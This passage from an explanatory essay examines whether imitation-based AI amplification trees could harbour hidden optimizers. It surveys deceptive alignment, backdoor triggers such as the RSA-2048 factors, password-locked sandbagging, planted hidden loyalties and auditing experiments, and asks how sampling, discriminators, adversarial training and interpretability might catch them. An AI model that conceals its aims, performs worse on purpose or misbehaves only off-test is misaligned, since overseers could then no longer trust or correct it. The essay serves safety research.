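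In his example, a person plans only a certain distance ahead, or cares about an outcome only up to a point, and the AI learns the planning without the limit. Suppose someone asks Hugh how many patients in a trial had liver failure. He reads the table, writes the number and stops. A planner with the same goal but no limit might use its answer to ask for access to the hospital's computers, to be more certain of the count.

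Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered, and accepted that small mistakes in copying a person might be harmless. He mainly worried that the model would plan better than any human, because planning without human limits may be simpler to describe than planning with them.

Cohen and Hutter reply that unlimited planning would fit the human data badly, because nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. Even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, or work to make ever smaller computer chips, do nothing like it. In their view, Krueger's argument uses "competence" in two senses. It means sensible, good-quality work that resembles what people do when the model is learning, but taking control of everything that might help when the model acts.

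They also consider a model that expects human planning in most situations and perfect planning in the few where people happened to choose perfectly. They call this a "curiously cumbersome" account of the data. Developers could hardly collect a record of only perfect choices, because people generally can't tell which choices are perfect.

The strength of this reply depends on how often the record shows Hugh stopping when he could have gone further. Suppose describing his limits takes 1,000 bits, and the learner halves a hypothesis's starting odds for each bit of length. The unlimited planner then starts ahead by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Suppose also that whenever Hugh could have gone further but didn't, the unlimited planner gives his choice a probability of one half, while the correct model predicts it with near certainty. Each such answer halves the unlimited planner's odds. After 1,000 of them the two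 hypotheses are level, and after 10,000 the odds against the unlimited planner are 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. But if only 100 of Hugh's 10,000 answers are like this, the unlimited planner is still ahead by 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1.

Cohen and Hutter could fairly object that one half is too high. If an unlimited planner would stop where Hugh did only one time in a thousand, about 100 revealing answers would cancel its head start. But a record of leaf questions may contain very few revealing answers. Extra resources don't help with multiplying 3 by 5019, so both planners write 15,057. Developers could add tasks that give Hugh a chance to overreach, such as offering him access to records he doesn't need, and train the model on his refusals.

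When someone put a similar objection to Krueger in a forum discussion, he called it a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was. He thought a neural network might learn in a series of sudden insights, discovering planning first and adding human limits and shortcuts only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. A bad plan from that period has no effect while developers are only comparing the model's answers with Hugh's, but it could have one if they stopped training too early or ran a half-trained model in the tree to collect subquestions.

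Yudkowsky argues more broadly that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous by itself. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. If an imitator uses the routine to predict how Hugh would order computers by email, the result is a list of keystrokes in memory, and nothing sends the emails.

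This is a good answer to the fear that a planning routine will escape control, but a weaker one to Krueger, because a leaf sends its answer to the node above. If the model has learned a version of Hugh without his limits, it will write what that version would write, and the node above will act on it.

### Which comes first, imitation or optimization

In 2022, Christiano distinguished two ways a model might both imitate people and optimize. It might optimize because the people it imitates do, or it might imitate people as a means of optimizing for something else. He expected most real systems to be messier than either.

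If the training record includes Hugh's working, the model can solve a hard statistical problem at a leaf by imitating him line by line. If the record has only his final figures, the model may have to solve the problem some other way in order to predict what he would write.

Christiano thought the language models of the time were strongly of the first type. They were much easier to get to solve a problem by having them imitate people solving it than by making the solution necessary for predicting people. He counted each stronger model of the first type as weak evidence that the change to the second type would come later than pessimists thought.

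He thought the important question was whether misaligned mesa-optimizers would appear before or after superhuman AI. Imitation can produce superhuman results without them, for example through very fast copies of people or copies with better tools, and HCH is an attempt to do this. Some participants found the distinction confusing, since a model that imitates an optimizer is also an optimizer. But the distinction is useful for the tree, because a model that plans only as part of imitating Hugh should stop where he would, while one that imitates him for its own purposes has no such reason to stop.

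Optimization that comes from imitation also depends on whom the model imitates. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that mistakes its own recent text for the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation wouldn't contain a working plan.

There are also arguments that prediction leads to optimization of the second type. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that very good prediction requires choosing what to think about. Those choices serve the goal of accuracy, he said, and most goals are easier to reach after gaining control of everything. He later added that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if models did it by thinking as people do.

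Cohen and Hutter answer the 2008 argument by considering what the part of the model that directs its attention could learn about its own effects. Its choices have only ever affected one computation, which ends when the model makes its prediction. The hypothesis that they affect nothing else is simpler and fits all the evidence so far. The goal of predicting accurately is also short-term, since nothing that happens after the prediction can make it more accurate.

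### When an exact model of a person is too complicated

In the same discussion, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a reason to expect the change Christiano described. She treated an imitator as a learner that prefers simple hypotheses. The networks of 2022 were too small to contain a model of a brain. Larger ones might fit one, but its description would be so long that the learner would give it a very low starting probability.

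But someone who understood evolution and the human environment could infer many features of the human brain. A hypothesis containing an agent able to make such inferences might therefore predict the person well while being much shorter than a full description of a brain. Kosoy expected agents rather than passive calculators because her theoretical work suggests that reasoning this sophisticated can't be fully separated from the pursuit of goals. She found it very believable that the models of the time had not reached this stage, and couldn't name a concrete milestone that would show when they had. She also warned that some of these ideas were only a day old.

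Another participant objected that such an agent would need a lot of computation for each answer, and a network has a limited amount. Kosoy replied that emulating a brain already takes so much computation that an agent might add little to the total.

Her argument applies most strongly when developers want an almost perfect copy. A leaf can be useful with a rough model of Hugh's judgement, but a ratio bound with a tiny ε may require a much more complete one. The imitator that asks Hugh when its candidate models disagree has a related problem, because its guarantees depend on w, the starting weight of the true model of Hugh, which is very small if Kosoy is right.

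Christiano suggested a stranger competitor in 2016, though he considered it only possible. Intelligent beings in some simpler universe might broadcast copies of data from worlds like ours, hoping that a predictor would come to rely on the copies and then reproduce a deliberate, well-timed error. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from a range of important, exploitable worlds, and that a hypothesis that makes the same pick without the beings is simpler, so a learner should prefer it. This doesn't refute Kosoy's argument, in which agents would gain weight by predicting people well, not by happening to pick the right world.

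### An inner agent that waits

A mesa-optimizer might also imitate Hugh only until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The model learns what training rewards and pursues it as a means to its own objective. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitators, roughly as follows:

1. Training might produce a network that simulates Hugh and reports the result.
2. It might instead produce a network whose output is under the control of an inner agent with a different goal.
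3. The agent believes that it is part of a program on Earth, that answers unlike Hugh's will lead training to change its weights, and that its answers will affect the world once training is over.
4. It therefore gives Hugh's answers during training to protect its goal, and pursues the goal afterwards.
5. Both networks fit the training record equally well.

The 2019 paper says only that training might produce a hidden optimizer, and its examples come from reinforcement learning. Hubinger thinks the argument applies to every kind of training.

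Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would hold the beliefs in step 3. Training selects it only for helping with the current prediction. It observes only the world's effects on the network, not the network's effects on the world, so it doesn't need to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment of the weights. It also doesn't need a concept of itself, since planning programs work well without one.

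A language model has other sources for such beliefs, because the text it learns from describes computers, training and language models. It can know these facts without planning with them, but an inner agent could use them. If developers keep training the imitator on subquestions from the running tree, some of its later training data will result from its own earlier outputs, and it could learn that what it writes has lasting effects. It would still gain nothing in training by using that knowledge, since each adjustment only rewards matching Hugh on the current question. Cohen and Hutter are therefore right that imitation gives an agent little reason to plan so far ahead, but it is less clear that the agent would lack the information to do so.

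They also doubt that the agent could protect its weights. Some other part of the network must predict what Hugh would write, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve the result. "A rock could do that", they write. They expect training to replace the agent with a fixed "yes", or to put its weights to better use, such as spotting cases where the prediction of Hugh is likely to be wrong. The agent can't prevent this, because its only alternative is to withhold approval, which would make the answers worse and cause larger changes to the weights.

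But training does not necessarily change a part of the network that always approves. If small adjustments to its weights don't affect the answer, the gradient for those weights is zero, and training on the loss alone leaves them as they are. They change only if something else acts on them, such as weight decay, which shrinks idle weights, or a better use for the same capacity. Developers often use weight decay, and capacity is valuable, so this part is likely to weaken, though it may not disappear.

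Cohen and Hutter say that this is "not a knockdown argument" and that it depends on the network's design. If the network uses the same weights more than once, the agent might share them with the part that predicts Hugh. They still expect the agent to fade. They compare it to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings, then gradually loses its ability with recordings when training continues with pictures only.

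The caveat matters for language models, which reuse all their weights for each word they write. A hidden agent would need to plan, and the imitator needs much the same ability to predict Hugh's plans, so training would maintain that ability. Only the agent's separate goal and whatever triggers it to act would be unused, and those might take up very little of the network. Researchers have deliberately built models with hidden aims, but this doesn't show whether imitation alone would produce one.

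### Planning found inside models

Recent experiments show that networks can learn to plan or optimize, but only some of those experiments involve imitation. Leading language models have been trained on rewards as well as on human text, as Cohen and colleagues note, so planning inside them could come from either kind of training.

In one clear case, networks trained on prediction learned to optimize, but only on a very small scale. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studied simplified transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences in which each item depends on a hidden mixture of earlier ones. The networks learned to estimate the mixture by carrying out one step of mirror descent, a standard optimization method, as they read the sequence. The only objective of this optimization is a better estimate of a few numbers.

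In larger models, it is hard to tell a plan from information that could merely serve one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) studied artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text, and found that how far ahead the models' computations reached depended on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't use, which is one thing a search over alternatives would need. But a model can hold information without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a place in the network as an active planning site only if changing the activity there changes the later output.

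Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a similar standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say a model plans if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and to prepare for it in the preceding words. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue "an accountant". To write "an", a model must already anticipate "accountant".

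The largest Qwen-3 model whose internal activity Hanna and Ameisen studied, with 14 billion weights, got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features that represented the coming noun, the models were less likely to write "an" where they should. When the researchers amplified those features in cases the models had got wrong, the models did drastically better on "an".

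Longer plans were rare. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the 14-billion-weight model completed the rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen altered its activity to favour a different rhyme, it ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the model was hardly preparing for it. Earlier work had found more planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" in advance and built the next line to lead up to that word.

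None of these language models is a pure imitator. The Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had further training to follow instructions, and Claude is a chat model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why imitation might encourage planning less than reinforcement learning does. In ordinary prediction training, the model sees the person's real earlier words, whatever it would have written itself. If it fails to prepare for "accountant", it still sees "an" before it has to predict the noun. A model that trains on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning helps it more.

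Game-playing networks give stronger evidence of planning, but they are trained by reinforcement learning. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites work that found learned look-ahead in chess networks and work that studied planning in a block-moving game. It also cites evidence that training on human ratings changes how language models represent the text they are about to write.

These results support the first step of Krueger's argument but not the last. Training a model to predict can produce some machinery for planning, and the amount appears to grow with the model's size. But the plans in the text experiments concerned the next few words, and none of these experiments found a language model pursuing a goal outside its text. The Qwen-3 models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the limits Hanna and Ameisen found may not apply to those.

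### One set of weights at every leaf

In a reply to Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano listed hidden optimizers, under the older name "optimization daemons", among the problems his approach had to solve.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that narrow tasks make mesa-optimizers less likely, so it helps that a leaf's task is small. They note that simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Similarly, a leaf that only multiplies single digits by four-digit numbers does not need a planner. The benefit shrinks if one model must answer every kind of leaf question in medicine, law and engineering, because the toy calculation then favours a search again.

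A leaf's limited view helps too, because an inner agent at a leaf that can't see the top question can't easily tell which false answer would advance a distant goal. If developers keep training on subquestions from the running tree, the agent may also be unable to tell training from real use, which would make it hard to hold back false answers until real use.

A model can pursue some aims while seeing only a fragment of the task. For example, a model that favours one drug manufacturer can act on that aim whenever the manufacturer's name appears in a fragment. The aim also persists after each call ends, because it is in the weights and the next call uses the same weights.

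Suppose the developers think there is a 1% chance that training an imitator produces a hidden optimizer. If they trained a separate imitator for each of the 125 leaves, and the risks were independent, there would be a 72% chance of at least one hidden optimizer in the tree. Most likely there would be only one or two, and votes among different imitators could often overrule them. If they used one model at every leaf, the chance would stay at 1%, but a hidden optimizer would be at all 125 leaves, with the same aim in every run. Three copies voting on an answer would then agree on the false one.

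If the model's aim leads one leaf to play down a side effect, it will probably lead other leaves with similar questions to do the same, even if the copies send each other no messages.

Small tasks give the least protection at the upper nodes, where the work is planning how to answer a question and the input reveals much more of what the answer is for. If the imitator fills those nodes too, a model with a hidden aim would choose the subquestions, answer them and judge the answers.

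## How an imitator could be tested before it replaces the human

Before developers replace Hugh with an imitator, they can grade its answers, compare them with his, search for questions that make it fail, and examine its network's internal activity. These checks differ greatly in how many questions they cover and in whether they could reveal a hidden aim.

### Counting failures in a sample

The simplest check is to ask the imitator n questions and have someone mark the answers. If it fails each question independently with probability p, the chance that all n answers are good is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. When p is 3/n, that chance is about e⁻³, or 5%. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

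Suppose the developer wants less than a 1% chance of any failure among the tree's 125 leaves. The failure rate at each leaf then has to be below 0.01/125, or 0.00008, and showing this takes 3/0.00008 = 37,500 clean tests. At 15 minutes each, one person would need nearly five working years to mark them. The developer would need 375 billion clean tests to show that the leaves add less than one in a billion to the chance of a disaster.

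The 1% also applies to only one run of the tree. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger considers a tester who initially considers every failure rate equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). With 37,500 such tests, that chance is about 0.3% for one run of 125 leaves, but 77% for a thousand runs.

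All of this assumes that the test questions are like those the imitator will meet in use. Suppose the tests leave out a type of question that makes up one in a thousand of the tree's subquestions, and the imitator fails on every question of that type. It can pass all 37,500 tests, yet about 12% of runs will contain a failure. More tests of the same types won't reveal these failures.

An imitator with a hidden aim could exploit such a gap. Hubinger repeats an example of Christiano's, in which a model misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A computer can quickly check the factors, but the testers can't produce them, so they never see the misbehaviour. The date would be a simpler signal, though testers can fake it if they think of it.

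A model that can't distinguish tests from use can still fail at random, and by luck it may pass every test and then fail at least once in use. With 37,500 tests and a thousand runs, the chance of this is highest, at about 50%, when the model fails about once in 85,000 answers. For a single run, the highest chance is only about 0.1%, so sampling works well when the tests greatly outnumber the uses.

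### Comparing predictions with human answers

Developers can instead collect a person's answers and see which of several predictors gave them the highest probability. In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky estimated how many answers it would take to expose a dishonest predictor this way. He considered a tree whose nodes exchange a quadrillion messages, where an attack on a billion of them could corrupt the result.

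Suppose the dishonest predictor is perfect except that it diverts a millionth of its probability to bad answers. Each time the person gives a normal answer, the predictor's odds against an honest rival are multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁶. A million answers shrink those odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so it takes about seven million human answers to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor (e⁷ is about 1,100). This is slow for the same reason that log loss does little to discourage inhuman answers. In Yudkowsky's version each answer is a day's work, so one person would need about 19,000 years.

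He was responding to a scheme in which developers train a million predictors and hope that at least one is honest. Among that many predictors, about a thousand could gain odds of 1,000 to 1 through lucky side bets, so he doubled the figure to 14 million answers. He thought, but wasn't sure, that developers might need that many for each bad predictor.

Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of answers per bad predictor should be enough, however rare its bad answers are. He didn't give a construction in that reply, and called it a tricky maths problem of the kind researchers are good at solving. He had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors anyway, partly because even a million might be too few.

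Choosing the questions well could save a lot of work in some cases. If a predictor puts 99% of its probability on a bad answer to one question in a million, a single human answer to that question cuts the predictor's odds a hundredfold. Developers might find the question by looking for places where predictors disagree, as they would when deciding what to ask Hugh. Choosing questions this way doesn't help if the predictor spreads its bad answers evenly, because no question stands out.

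Yudkowsky also saw no way to make the scheme work with imperfect imitators. An honest imitator with a KL divergence of a thousandth of a nat per question loses odds a thousand times as fast as his otherwise perfect dishonest predictor, so the comparison would eliminate the honest one first. Christiano thought mathematicians could probably solve this problem too.

### A model trained to spot the difference

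Krueger worried that an imitator might plan without human limits. In reply, Jessica Taylor suggested that developers could train a second model, a discriminator, to tell the imitator's behaviour from the human's. The human is corrigible, meaning that he accepts correction and helps people stay in charge. Taylor argued that an imitator that wasn't corrigible would act differently from him at some point, and that a good enough discriminator would detect the difference.

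For example, the person might be able to take over the AI laboratory by force, but never does so in the training data. A discriminator wouldn't need to be very capable to predict that he probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either. Taylor acknowledged that developers would need some argument that the discriminator's judgement generalises to new situations, and that a subtler takeover would be harder to recognise.

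For those subtler cases, she required that the discriminator see the imitator's internal states, so that it could examine any harmful plan the imitator thought up. She argued that recognising a plan as harmful and uncharacteristic of the human is no harder than inventing it, so a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator should be able to recognise it.

She noted that the usual discriminators lack this access, and gave a smaller example of what they miss. An imitator should choose among Hugh's possible answers using fresh random numbers. If it instead uses a fixed calculation on the question, its calls aren't independent, which violates premise 4. A discriminator that sees one answer per question may not detect this.

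Krueger replied that it isn't realistic to expect an imitation that an ideal discriminator can't tell from the human. He thought such an imitation might be possible one day and was worth studying for theory's sake, but he was concerned with systems that people might build in the coming decades.

A real discriminator may also be easy to fool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attackers used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute to train an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. The essay argues that ordinary imitation gives a model little incentive to fool a checker, because its score depends on matching recorded human behaviour. Training the imitator to get past the discriminator creates that incentive.

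### Searching for the worst case

In 2018, Christiano described adversarial training, verification and transparency as three ways to stop a model from ever failing catastrophically, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs.

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developers train the model on those inputs. Christiano worries that each failure will be harder to find than the last. If it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure, a year of searching finds 24 failures and a thousand years finds 34. A widely used system may then fail on inputs that its testers had no realistic chance of finding.

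At Christiano's suggestion, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method on a modest task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used one model to add a sentence to a story and trained a second to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. Contractors then looked for injuries that this filter missed. In one case, a character asks what is wrong with his hand, and the next sentence reveals that he has only one. The researchers trained the filter on these failures and on rewordings of them. They also gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements.

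After this training, contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. That is progress, but contractors could still break the filter in under an hour on average. When the researchers attacked it themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

Ordinary sampling didn't reveal the improvement. In a test on 100,033 passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries, every version of the filter missed two or three. The filter missed so few partly because the researchers set it to reject anything slightly suspicious, including about a quarter of the harmless passages. The organisers of a tree could be equally strict at the leaves, but would lose many good answers.

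Even the best adversary can't produce a test input that contains the factors of RSA-2048. For such cases, Hubinger develops Christiano's proposal that the adversary only describe the input, for instance as "one that contains the factors". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on such inputs, and training penalises the model accordingly. This works only if the overseer can predict the model's behaviour without seeing an actual input.

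Verification aims to prove that no input causes a catastrophe. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and they need a precise statement of what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the standard. Similarly, a proof could show that a fast imitator of Hugh always agrees with a slow one, but it couldn't show that the slow one agrees with Hugh.

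Transparency means looking inside the network. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve maths problems and see only their answers. The aliens might conclude that humans always solve whatever they are given. If the aliens could read minds, they might learn that the humans obey only because they fear death and would escape given the chance.

He thought this approach better suited to malign failures than to benign ones. A malign failure takes intelligence, and a network becomes intelligent only through training, so the part of the network responsible for the failure must already do something on the training data. Developers might therefore detect it by watching how the network answers ordinary questions, without finding the question that triggers the failure. He called this reasoning extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. He also warned against repeatedly training away whatever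 the tools reveal, because this may leave only the failures they can't reveal. Developers who find one potential catastrophe this way should usually treat it as a near miss and rethink their methods.

### An overseer with inside information

Christiano also wanted a way to judge individual answers, which he calls informed oversight. A smarter overseer examines an answer along with information about how the model produced it. For example, developers could train a second model, which shares weights with the first, to explain the first model's answers. If a leaf played down a side effect to help a manufacturer, the overseer would learn this from the explanation even if the summary looked normal.

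Christiano hoped amplification would produce a smarter overseer. A tree of many imitators, with time to discuss a single answer, should be able to see through one imitator that answered quickly.

If the imitators share a hidden aim, an overseer made of them may have it too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. One of his suggestions is to build the overseer from an older version of the model that developers already trust. If a later version misbehaves, developers can search the saved versions for the point where the misbehavior began and retrain from just before it. This requires at least one early version that was trustworthy and able to judge its successors.

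### Audits of model internals in 2025 and 2026

Researchers test audits by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it. In one such test in 2025, three of four human teams found a hidden aim that Anthropic had trained into a model.

Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading answers, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that underperformed deliberately and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right.

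Detectors that read the models' internal activity did better than reading answers alone. They correctly flagged one cheat as suspicious but also gave false alarms, partly because the first team had taught the models distracting habits such as double negatives.

The models that deliberately underperformed were hardest to catch when they had learned to imitate a weaker model's real answers. Similarly, a leaf that reports no progress on a statistical problem, as Hugh sometimes would, may be unable to solve it or may be hiding that it can. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both of the deliberately underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

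In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. The best tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the network.

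Tools that read or altered internal activity helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only mild training against confession. They made almost no difference for models trained on examples of the behaviour, and they slightly lowered success when the training against confession was stronger. An imitator learns from examples of Hugh's answers, so the results for models trained on examples are probably more relevant to it.

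Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into English. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. Anthropic tested the tool on a model whose hidden motive, much like the shopkeeper's, was to do whatever it believed an automatic grader would rate highly. AI auditors without access to the model's training data identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

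The same tool's descriptions suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. If an imitator can also tell tests from real use, 37,500 sampled tests without a failure are much weaker evidence of how it will behave once it replaces the human.

Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include invented details. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this weakness lies in the method itself. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activity, but the text may still misdescribe what the activity does. They prefer to change the activity and observe the result. In their example, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, replaced its internal representation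 of Texas with one of California, and got the answer "Sacramento". Developers could test a leaf this way by suppressing a suspected preference for a manufacturer and checking whether the summary changes.

The success rates above may not carry over to a real imitator. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models, then trained 96 more to copy the habits from other models' answers. The copies showed a habit about as often as their teachers did, but it was generally much harder to detect with tools that examine a model's internals. An imitator of Hugh also learns from someone else's answers, although its teacher is a person.

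Other evidence suggests that some tests underestimate how well audits work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour in a model often damages its general abilities. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, one common tool revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). An undamaged imitator might therefore be easier to audit than the damaged models researchers use to test their tools.

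### Which premises the checks support

The checks mostly concern premise 3 of the substitution argument, that the imitator's writing has the same distribution as Hugh's on every input, and premise 4, that its calls are independent.

| Check | Premise it supports | Limits of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3, loosely | Shows that failures are rare on similar questions, not that the answers match Hugh's |
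| Comparison with Hugh's answers | 3, and 4 if he answers related questions together | Covers only questions like those he answered |
| Discriminator | 3, and 4 if it sees internal states | Detects only differences it has learned to recognise |
| Adversarial training | 3 | Covers inputs that the adversary can find or describe |
| Verification | 3 | Compares the imitator with a model of Hugh |
| Informed oversight and internal audits | 3, indirectly | Give evidence about motives, and so about answers nobody has tested |

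Premise 2, that a node affects the world only through what it writes, depends mainly on what engineers allow the program to reach. An internal audit could provide further evidence if it showed whether the model was working on anything besides its answer. No test of the imitator supports Premise 1, that the all-human tree is trustworthy. To test it, the organisers would have to run small trees of real people and see what they do.
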